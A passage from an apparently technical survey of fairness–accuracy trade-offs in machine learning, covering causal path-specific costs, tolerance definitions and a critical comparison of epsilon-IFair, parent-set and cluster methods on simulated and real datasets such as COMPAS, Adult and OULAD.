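Under squared error, the prediction for each of the two rare combinations moves by 6.9 percentage points, the prediction for each common one moves by 1.7, and one prediction falls below zero.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, avoids this. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the best correction is proportional to h multiplied by Ŷ(1 − Ŷ). Because Ŷ(1 − Ŷ) is tiny when a prediction is close to 0 or 1, the 1% prediction hardly moves and the 25% prediction moves further. The fair prediction appears on both sides of the equation, so the modeller has to try different penalty weights, solving a quadratic equation for each person, until the gap reaches its target. The correction takes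 the simple linear form again if the modeller measures the effect of A as a log odds ratio.

### Limits on the whole distribution

A limit on the mean gap reduces accuracy less than other kinds of limit, because it leaves the rest of the distribution free. The effect of stricter limits can be studied in the case where nothing causes A and no attribute is admissible, so that the interventional distributions equal the observed distributions in the groups. One can then compare people at the same rank in their own groups, such as the two medians. Wasserstein distances summarise these differences over all ranks.

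*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) derives the best predictor under squared error for three such distances. Suppose the groups are equally large, and their best predictions differ by 0.05 at every rank in the lower half and by 0.35 at every rank in the upper half, so the mean gap is 0.2, as in the small model. A limit of 0.1 has the following effects.

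| What the limit of 0.1 applies to | Gap left in lower half | Gap left in upper half | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Average absolute difference | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0031 |
| Root mean square difference | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0056 |
| Largest difference | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0078 |

The limit on the means subtracts 0.1 from the gap at every rank, which reverses the gap in the lower half. The limit on the average absolute difference reduces each gap by 0.15, or to zero if the gap is smaller than that. The limit on the root mean square shrinks every gap by the same factor, and the limit on the largest difference reduces only the gaps above 0.1. The strictest of the four reduces accuracy three times as much as the limit on the means.

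In the small model, the two groups' predictions differ by 0.2 at every rank, so all four limits increase the error by the same amount. Total variation also depends on the spread of the predictions. For predictors of the form cX + gA plus a constant, a limit on total variation increases the error by about 0.0076 at ε = 0.05, compared with 0.0056 for a limit on the mean.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) describes the best predictor when the distribution of predictions must be exactly equal across groups. This predictor finds a person's rank within their group and averages the groups' best predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. In the small model, the earlier applicant with a best prediction of 0.26 has the same rank as someone in the other group with a best prediction of 0.46, so both receive 0.36.

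Some researchers set the tolerance relative to the unfairness of the best predictor. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) defines it as a fraction α of that unfairness, where 0 means exact equality and 1 means no constraint. Because unfairness is measured as a squared distance, halving every gap corresponds to α = 0.25. The loss of accuracy is (1 − √α)² times the loss under exact fairness, so at α = 0.25 it is one quarter of that loss.

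*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) finds the same relation for a relaxed form of counterfactual fairness that compares students only with others of the same underlying ability. A relative tolerance makes the accuracy gained by relaxing the constraint predictable, but it permits a larger absolute gap when the original predictor is more unfair.

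### The cost of removing each causal path

A user may want to know how much removing each of A's influences would reduce accuracy. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) divide the difference between groups into three effects: a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect from variables associated with A that A does not cause. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction error when the best predictor must remove one more of these effects. The remaining effects must be as large in the predictions as in the outcome, so the predictor cannot compensate for a removed effect by exaggerating a remaining one.

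The losses from removing all three effects in turn add up to the total excess loss. The loss from each step depends on the order, because two paths may carry overlapping information. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average each effect's loss over the six possible orders. This average is the effect's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among its contributors. They also compute how much removing each effect reduces the demographic parity gap. Dividing this reduction by the effect's excess loss gives the causal fairness/utility ratio, which measures the fairness gained per unit of accuracy lost.

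Removing each effect separately can reduce accuracy more than limiting their total. In the small model, exact fairness produces an accuracy loss of only 0.01 because the direct and indirect effects may cancel. If both effects must be zero separately, a predictor of the form cX + gA plus a constant must have c = g = 0, and the loss rises to 0.05. Allowing curved functions of X reduces the loss to about 0.022, still more than twice the loss when the effects may cancel.

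Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three datasets. In the COMPAS data on reoffending in Broward County, they compared white and non-white defendants. In a credit dataset, they compared predictions of default for women and men. For both, they measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Dataset and effect removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in parity gap | Reduction per unit of loss |
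|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, indirect | about 12% | 5% | about 0.4 |
| COMPAS, spurious | 6% | 3% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS, direct | negligible | not stated | not stated |
| Credit, indirect | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Credit, direct or spurious | no significant change | no significant change | not distinguishable from 0 |

In the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effect reduced the gap most, but removing the spurious effect gained more fairness for each unit of accuracy lost. In the third dataset, on the salaries of US government employees, removing the indirect effect of gender caused the largest loss, and removing the direct effect had the best ratio. This ratio does not show which effects are unfair, since removing a discriminatory effect may reduce accuracy more than removing a legitimate one.

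The accuracy losses may also be slightly too low. The training procedure searches for the smallest penalty weight at which significance tests no longer detect a violation, so part of the forbidden effect may remain. A predictor that keeps some of this effect is more accurate than one that removes it fully.

Courts may consider such figures. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a reason to treat a practice as a business necessity.

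### Whether fairness really costs accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal perspective, fairness and utility are "almost always in tension." Zuo and colleagues write of an "inherent competition" between accuracy and fairness. Other researchers report that the trade-off is negligible or doesn't exist. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different definitions of fairness and different test data.

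*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, discusses fairness as equal error rates between groups. A perfect predictor meets this condition because it makes no errors in any group, and a nearly perfect model would lose little accuracy by meeting it. The paper cites work in which collecting more data, or accounting for bias in existing data, improved both fairness and accuracy.

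Interventional fairness is different because a perfect predictor can fail it. If an employer in the small model could foresee every applicant's job performance exactly, the predictions would still have a gap of 0.2. Better data can reduce every predictor's error without removing the extra error that the tolerance causes. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about exact counterfactual fairness, where the smallest possible extra error depends only on how strongly the outcome depends on A.

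If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a fairness constraint can't make the best possible predictor more accurate. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy that Plečko and Bareinboim find is therefore guaranteed in principle, and their result is useful because it shows how large the trade-off is. In practice, a constraint may still improve a model trained on limited data, because it can make the model less likely to fit noise. If the best predictor already has almost no gap, constraining it loses almost no accuracy, which explains the results for the direct and spurious effects in the credit data.

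The result changes if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose Y in the small model is a supervisor's rating, and part of the 0.2 advantage for A = 1 is favouritism. Let b be the part that is real. The predictor 0.2X − (0.2 − s)(A − 0.5) has a gap of s. Its excess error, measured against ratings with the favouritism removed, is (s − b)²/4.

| Gap of the predictor | Recorded ratings | Corrected, half the advantage is real | Corrected, none of it is real |
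|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0 |

If none of the advantage is real, tightening the tolerance always improves accuracy, so the exactly fair predictor is the most accurate. If half of it is real, tightening the tolerance improves accuracy until the gap reaches 0.1, and tightening it further reduces accuracy.

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) demonstrate the reversal in a simulation of credit applications. They generate one dataset in which A affects the applicants' attributes and the outcome, and another, the "fair world", in which it affects neither. They then train classifiers on the first dataset with increasingly strong fairness penalties. The fairer classifiers are less accurate on test data from the world they were trained on, but more accurate on test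 data from the fair world.

The fair world changes the inputs as well as the outcomes, which can affect accuracy. In the small model, everyone's test score would lose the advantage that comes from A. The predictor 0.2X would then be correct without adjustment, and subtracting 0.2A would add 0.01 to the error by correcting for an advantage that no longer exists. A model therefore needs the same kind of inputs in training and in use. Leininger and colleagues recommend transforming the data first, then training and testing on the transformed version.

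One test of this used 83,808 applications for housing loans in Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of black applicants. Two methods approximate the fair world by changing each black applicant's attributes and recorded decision to those at the same rank among white applicants, or something close to it. The results below are for models trained and tested on each version of the data.

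| Data | Parity gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.191 | 0.716 |
| First transformation | 0.011 | 0.712 |
| Second transformation | 0.006 | 0.713 |

Each row scores predictions against different outcomes, so the similar AUROC values don't show that fairness barely reduced accuracy. When Leininger and colleagues scored constrained models on the original outcomes, accuracy fell slightly. They attribute the small drop to the small share of black applicants (5.2%), which fits the factor p(1 − p) in the squared-error formula.

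On the transformed data, stronger fairness penalties again improved accuracy. Leininger and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformation approximates the fair world, but the simulation is stronger evidence because the fair world is known there. Both methods aim to remove the association between race and approval, so a predictor with equal approval rates should be more accurate on the transformed data whether or not the original association was unfair. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every effect of race as unjust and assume a known causal graph.

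*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one on unbiased data when the training records are a biased selection of people. It finds no comparably simple conditions for outcomes recorded with error, such as unfair ratings. The last column of the ratings table works because the error there is exactly the effect of A.

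The recorded data can't determine b, because the same ratings are compatible with any split between real performance and favouritism. Estimating b requires other evidence, such as an objective measure of output.

Even when the outcome is rightly considered unfair, a fairer predictor can still lose useful accuracy. If unequal ratings misreport performance, a fairer predictor serves the employer better. But an unpaid loan is usually a real loss, even if past discrimination left the borrower less able to repay. A lender who predicts what would have happened in a fair world still makes or loses money depending on whether borrowers repay in the actual one.

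## The trade-off measured in experiments

Researchers have measured the trade-off between accuracy and interventional fairness in three sets of experiments. Penalising the gap usually removed much of it, with a moderate increase in error. But none of the experiments fixed a tolerance and reported the error at it, so we can't tell from them how much a tolerance such as 0.05 would increase error.

Zuo and colleagues tested epsilon-IFair. Li and colleagues tested their method, called the parent-set method here because it searches for the possible parents of the sensitive attribute, A. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* tested both against its cluster method. All three papers also compare against simpler models. The unconstrained model uses every recorded attribute and has no penalty, and the unaware model leaves out only A. The exact model uses only non-descendants of A, so it has no gap if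 the causal graph is right.

### Random graphs with a known structure

Zuo and colleagues generated ten random causal graphs at each of four sizes, from 5 variables with 8 arrows to 30 variables with 60 arrows. The outcome was the last variable in the causal order, and the sensitive attribute A was chosen at random. Each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normal noise. They generated 1,000 records from each graph and used 100 of them for testing. They trained epsilon-IFair with six penalty weights from 0 to 100 and measured the gap as an MMD on people simulated from the true equations.

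The results appear as plots, without tables of values. The unconstrained and unaware models had the lowest errors and the largest gaps. The exact model had almost no gap but a much higher error. Epsilon-IFair fell between these extremes, and at some penalty weights its gap was close to the exact model's while its error was close to the unconstrained model's.

In the small model, discarding X loses five times as much accuracy as keeping X and cancelling A's influence. Epsilon-IFair's advantage over the exact model may therefore come more from keeping the descendants of A than from tolerating a gap.

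The main simulations were favourable to the method, because Zuo and colleagues derived the partly directed graph from the true one and added whatever knowledge the gap calculation needed. They then made the task harder in several ways:

- With 10 and 20 variables, an algorithm learned the graph from the data.
- With 10 variables, they varied the share of undirected edges whose true direction they supplied, from 10% to 100%.
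- They replaced the linear equations with non-linear ones, and compared fitted densities with the true equations.
- They trained on four graphs that left the gap unidentified, using the average over the possible directions.

The trade-off looked similar in all these checks. The amount of background knowledge should make little difference once the gap can be identified from the graph, because the same formula then applies.

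Zuo and colleagues also repeated the main simulations with one to three randomly chosen admissible attributes. The pattern was the same except in the largest graphs, with 30 variables and three admissible attributes, where no trade-off was apparent. They conclude that the trade-off depends on the data, but they don't explain this case. Holding three attributes fixed may have blocked most of A's influence, so that the best predictor's gap was already small.

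### Student grades and loan defaults

For the 395 mathematics students, Zuo and colleagues predicted the average of three test grades, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The exact model had to drop only sex and the four attributes that sex affects in the learned graph, but its error still rose. Epsilon-IFair again gave a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

The test set of 39 students is too small to measure errors or gaps reliably. On the larger simulated training set, the gap approached zero for the exact model and for epsilon-IFair with strong penalties, but this confirms only that the optimisation worked on the data it was given.

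The loan dataset covers 32,581 borrowers, but Zuo and colleagues used only those aged 23 or 30. They could not run the exact model because every other attribute descends from age in the causal graph. Epsilon-IFair's accuracy fell as the gap between its predictions for the two ages shrank.

Accuracy is a weak measure for this task. If 80% of borrowers repay, a constant predictor that always outputs "will repay" is right 80% of the time and has no gap. The experiment did not include such a predictor, so it is hard to judge how useful the most strongly penalised models were.

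### Simulations with learned graphs

In their main test, Li and colleagues generated random linear models with 10 to 40 variables and 1,000 records each, and an algorithm learned the graph from those records. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, and unfairness by the root mean squared difference between predictions under the two interventions. The table shows their averages for 10 variables at two noise levels.

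| Model | Error, noise 1.5 | Unfairness, noise 1.5 | Error, noise 2.5 | Unfairness, noise 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 0.185 |
| Unaware | 0.587 | 0.150 | 0.674 | 0.065 |
| Exact, learned graph | 0.747 | 0.128 | 0.774 | 0.052 |
| Epsilon-IFair | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.732 | 0.055 |
| Parent-set method | 0.623 | 0.119 | 0.719 | 0.049 |
| Exact, true graph | 0.757 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |

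At the higher noise level, leaving out A achieved most of the improvement, lowering unfairness by 0.120 while raising the error by 0.007. The parent-set method lowered unfairness by a further 0.016 but raised the error by another 0.045. Leaving out A helped much less at the lower noise level, so a user can't rely on it.

Errors in the graph can make the exact model unfair. Its unfairness is zero with the true graph but 0.128 with the learned graph at the lower noise level, which is higher than that of the parent-set method. With the learned graph, the exact model discarded useful attributes and still kept some descendants of A that the graph had misclassified.

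As the share of true arrows supplied rose from 0% to 50%, the parent-set method and epsilon-IFair became fairer and more accurate. The exact model became fairer but less accurate, because it had fewer attributes left to use.

Both penalised methods were less fair when A had causes of its own. With no parents of A, unfairness was 0.035 for the parent-set method and 0.041 for epsilon-IFair. With four parents, it was 0.103 and 0.110, respectively.

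Li and colleagues state that their method beat epsilon-IFair on both error and unfairness in every scenario, but their tables contain small exceptions. With 30 variables and the lower noise level, their method's error was 0.597, compared with 0.589 for epsilon-IFair. In a yes/no version with 30 variables, its unfairness was 0.069, compared with 0.068. The two methods were close in most of these simulations.

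They also varied C, the threshold below which their penalty ignores an individual effect, from 0 to 0.20. A larger C lowered the error and raised unfairness, and a larger penalty weight did the opposite. C is the closest thing to a tolerance in any of these experiments, but they don't discuss whether the resulting unfairness stayed below C.

Average unfairness can also be below a tolerance while some datasets far exceed it. At the higher noise level, the parent-set method's unfairness averages 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.073. Since unfairness can't be negative, at least one simulated dataset must have had a value of about 0.16 or more.

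### Simulations based on real records

Li and colleagues tested on three real datasets: COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute; Adult, an income dataset, with sex; and OULAD, records of Open University students, with disability. They learned a partly directed graph from each dataset, picked at random one of the fully directed graphs it allowed, and treated that graph as the truth. They estimated the strengths of its arrows with linear regressions. The true effect of A is therefore known within the simulation, but the chosen graph may differ from the one that produced the original records.

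| Model | COMPAS error | COMPAS unfairness | Adult error | Adult unfairness | OULAD error | OULAD unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.256 | 0.273 | 0.433 | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.088 |
| Unaware | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.436 | 0.409 | 0.502 | 0.031 |
| Exact, learned graph | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.611 | 0.187 | 0.503 | 0.029 |
| Epsilon-IFair | 0.235 | 0.190 | 0.413 | 0.155 | 0.499 | 0.027 |
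| Parent-set method | 0.219 | 0.179 | 0.375 | 0.171 | 0.491 | 0.024 |

On the Adult dataset, epsilon-IFair was fairer and the parent-set method was more accurate, so neither was better overall. The two methods may represent different points on the trade-off. Comparing them properly would require measuring each method's error at the same level of unfairness.

### Why the constrained models had lower errors

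On all three datasets, both penalised methods had lower errors than the unconstrained model. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of their approach but do not explain it. A constraint can't improve the best possible predictor on data like these, as explained in the previous section, so the unconstrained model must have been worse than it could have been.

One plausible cause is that a penalty reduced overfitting. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 100 batches, which left only about 62 records per batch for COMPAS, 330 for OULAD and 490 for Adult. The methods' different training procedures are another possible cause.

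The errors suggest that some models trained poorly. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, predicting the average outcome for everyone, without using any inputs, gives an error of at most 0.5. On that scale, the exact model's error of 0.611 on Adult is worse than predicting the average, and the unconstrained model's error of 0.502 on OULAD is no better.

Running each penalised method with a penalty weight of zero would separate these explanations from any benefit of fairness, because only the penalty would change. Until someone does this, the lower errors are not evidence that fairness can be imposed without increasing error. In Li and colleagues' simulations on random graphs, increasing the penalty raised the error.

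### A test of both methods by another researcher

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* is the closest of the three papers to an independent test, because its author designed neither epsilon-IFair nor the parent-set method. But the paper also proposes a competitor, the cluster method, and sets the methods' penalty weights differently. It chooses the cluster method's weight using validation data, takes epsilon-IFair's from the range in the original paper, and uses the published code's default for the parent-set method.

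The main simulations had 15, 30 or 45 variables, with 20 datasets of 5,000 records at each size. A was a group of three yes/no variables, and the simulation multiplied its direct effect on the outcome by five to build in bias. Other simulations used denser graphs, with twice as many arrows per variable on average. The table compares the smallest sparse graphs with the largest dense ones, both with linear equations. Unfairness is an MMD calculated from the true equations.

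| Model | Error, 15 variables, sparse | Unfairness, 15 variables, sparse | Error, 45 variables, dense | Unfairness, 45 variables, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.523 | 0.259 | 0.492 | 0.061 |
| Unaware | 0.774 | 0.071 | 0.928 | 0.023 |
| Epsilon-IFair | 0.647 | 0.069 | 0.503 | 0.302 |
| Parent-set method | 0.875 | 0.069 | 0.767 | 0.044 |
| Cluster method | 0.643 | 0.060 | 0.498 | 0.020 |
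| Exact, true graph | 0.957 | 0 | 0.727 | 0 |

In the sparse graphs, epsilon-IFair removed 73% of the measured unfairness and raised the error by 24%. The parent-set method reached the same level of unfairness with a much higher error, whereas Li and colleagues reported the opposite order. Epsilon-IFair was also more accurate and slightly fairer with 30 and 45 variables. Different tuning may explain part of the reversal.

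In the dense graphs, epsilon-IFair's unfairness was five times that of the unconstrained model. The paper attributes this to undirected edges at A, which epsilon-IFair's main formula assumes are absent. The earlier two-variable example shows how a penalty can increase unfairness. If X affects A but the modeller assumes the reverse, subtracting 0.2A from the predictor 0.2X raises the gap from 0 to 0.2.

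Even with the correct partly directed graph in place of the learned one, epsilon-IFair's unfairness in this setting was 0.108, compared with 0.061 for the unconstrained model. If the direction of the edges at A is unknown, it is therefore worth comparing the trained predictor with an unconstrained one before assuming that the penalty helped.

The penalty can also lower accuracy without narrowing the gap. In sparse non-linear simulations with 45 variables, the unconstrained model had an error of 0.928 and unfairness of 0.021, while Epsilon-IFair had an error of 0.962 and unfairness of 0.023.

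*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* also reports simulations with a group of three yes/no admissible attributes. With 15 variables and linear equations, the unconstrained model had an error of 0.559 and unfairness of 0.244. The cluster method reduced unfairness to 0.058 with an error of 0.777, and epsilon-IFair reduced it to 0.099 with an error of 0.786. The published code for the parent-set method does not support admissible attributes, so the comparison omits it.

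Three yes/no sensitive attributes have eight combinations, which form 28 pairs. Definition 3.1 compares each pair at each of the eight settings of the admissible attributes, so it requires 224 comparisons here. The paper combines these into a single unfairness score.

### Adult, German credit and OULAD

The same paper tested the methods on three real datasets. The sensitive attributes were gender and race in Adult, gender and age in the German credit data, and disability in OULAD. The paper measured accuracy by AUC (called AUROC in the previous section), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

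| Model | Adult AUC | Adult unfairness | German AUC | German unfairness | OULAD AUC | OULAD unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.697 | 0.061 |
| Unaware | 0.805 | 0.018 | 0.695 | 0.101 | 0.654 | 0.004 |
| Epsilon-IFair | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.756 | 0.082 | 0.641 | 0.005 |
| Parent-set method | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.750 | 0.151 | 0.639 | 0.003 |
| Cluster method | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 | 0.660 | 0.001 |
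| Exact, assumed graph | 0.709 | 0 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.628 | 0 |

The trade-off varied a lot between datasets. On Adult, epsilon-IFair halved the measured unfairness and lowered AUC by 0.062, while the cluster method lowered it by 0.045 for about the same reduction in unfairness. On the German data, the cluster method removed more than 60% of the unfairness and lowered AUC by only 0.002. On OULAD, leaving out disability removed more than 90% of the unfairness, so there was little left for the more elaborate methods to remove.

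The exact model was the least accurate on all three datasets. On the German data its AUC was 0.582, so discarding every descendant of gender and age removed most of the model's ability to distinguish good credit risks from bad.

No constrained model beat the unconstrained one here, although Li and colleagues used two of the same datasets. AUC and squared error measure different things, but the contrasting results are a further reason to suspect that Li and colleagues' lower errors came from their experimental setup.

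### Which differences are larger than the noise

Many of the standard deviations in these papers are larger than the differences between methods. In the sparse simulations with 15 variables, average unfairness was 0.060 for the cluster method (standard deviation 0.054) and 0.069 for epsilon-IFair (standard deviation 0.031). But a standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, and an average over 20 datasets is about 4.5 times as precise as a single result.

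| Comparison in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* | Difference | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained and cluster method, unfairness, 15 variables | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Epsilon-IFair and cluster method, unfairness, 15 variables | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Epsilon-IFair and cluster method, unfairness, Adult | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Epsilon-IFair and cluster method, AUC, Adult | 0.017 | 0.005 |

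These standard errors treat the results of the two methods as independent. The reduction in unfairness compared with the unconstrained model is clear, but the data do not establish which of the two penalised methods is fairer in these tests. The cluster method's higher AUC on Adult seems real. By the same calculation, epsilon-IFair's lower unfairness on Adult in Li and colleagues' tests also seems real, since the difference of 0.016 is about seven standard errors if all 100 batches count as independent results.

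Random graphs add a lot of variation unrelated to the methods. Li and colleagues picked the outcome and the sensitive attribute at random, so A may have affected the inputs strongly in some graphs and hardly at all in others. Reporting the average difference between two methods run on the same graphs would remove much of this variation, but none of the papers does so.

For the real datasets in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, the 20 results come from the same source data with different random seeds. The spread among them shows the effect of randomness in the procedure, but not how much the results would change with a new sample of people.

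### Unfairness scores with different meanings

The unconstrained model's unfairness on the Adult dataset was 0.506 in one paper and 0.030 in another, but these figures aren't comparable because the papers measured unfairness differently. Li and colleagues simulated data with sex as the sensitive attribute and measured the root mean squared difference in predictions. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* used gender and race together, reweighted real records and measured the maximum mean discrepancy.

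A predictor can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In the small model, |X − 0.5| has the same distribution under both interventions, so its MMD is zero, but the root mean squared difference between each person's two predictions is about 0.86. Li and colleagues' measure is closer to a limit on individual changes than to the population condition in Definition 3.1.

The score does relate to a tolerance, because the difference between two means can't exceed the root mean squared difference between paired predictions. A score of 0.024 on OULAD therefore implies a mean gap of at most 0.024 in the simulated population. An MMD score alone gives no such bound.

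For one dataset, Adult, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* also plots the quantity that Definition 3.1 limits, which is how much the probability of a positive prediction changes between combinations of gender and race. It describes the cluster method's predictions as "sufficiently fair" but does not say what difference would have been too large.

### The graph behind the score

In simulations from random graphs, the experimenter knows the true equations and can calculate the gap directly. With real data, the experimenter has to assume a causal graph first. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* took its graphs for the Adult, German and OULAD datasets from earlier papers, which had built them from expert knowledge or learned them from data. The exact model's unfairness of zero in those tests follows from the assumed graph, so it isn't an independent finding.

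An error in the graph can also change which method looks best. If the assumed graph omits an arrow from gender to education, the evaluation misses gender's effect on predictions through education, and a predictor that relies on education can look fairer than it is. Reporting results under several plausible graphs would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of graph.

*Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Cohausz, 2025) found that adding background knowledge normally available in fairness problems made learned causal graphs more accurate, which helped in assessing fairness.

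### Results without a stated tolerance

None of the three papers reports the most accurate predictor that meets a chosen tolerance together with an upper confidence limit for that predictor's gap. Most of their tests have no admissible attributes, so they measure the total effect of A. An employer who accepts a strength test as a valid criterion would want to know how much accuracy is lost by limiting only the influence of A that does not pass through the test. That loss could be much smaller than the loss from limiting the total effect.

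A more useful experiment would fix several tolerances, such as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, measure the gap in final decisions, and report the error of the best predictor that passes an equivalence test at each tolerance. The larger datasets have enough records for this. For example, a tenth of Adult is about 4,900 people, which could be enough to show that a predictor meets a tolerance of 0.05 for sex if the estimated gap were 0.02 and the sample included at least 1,500 people of each sex.
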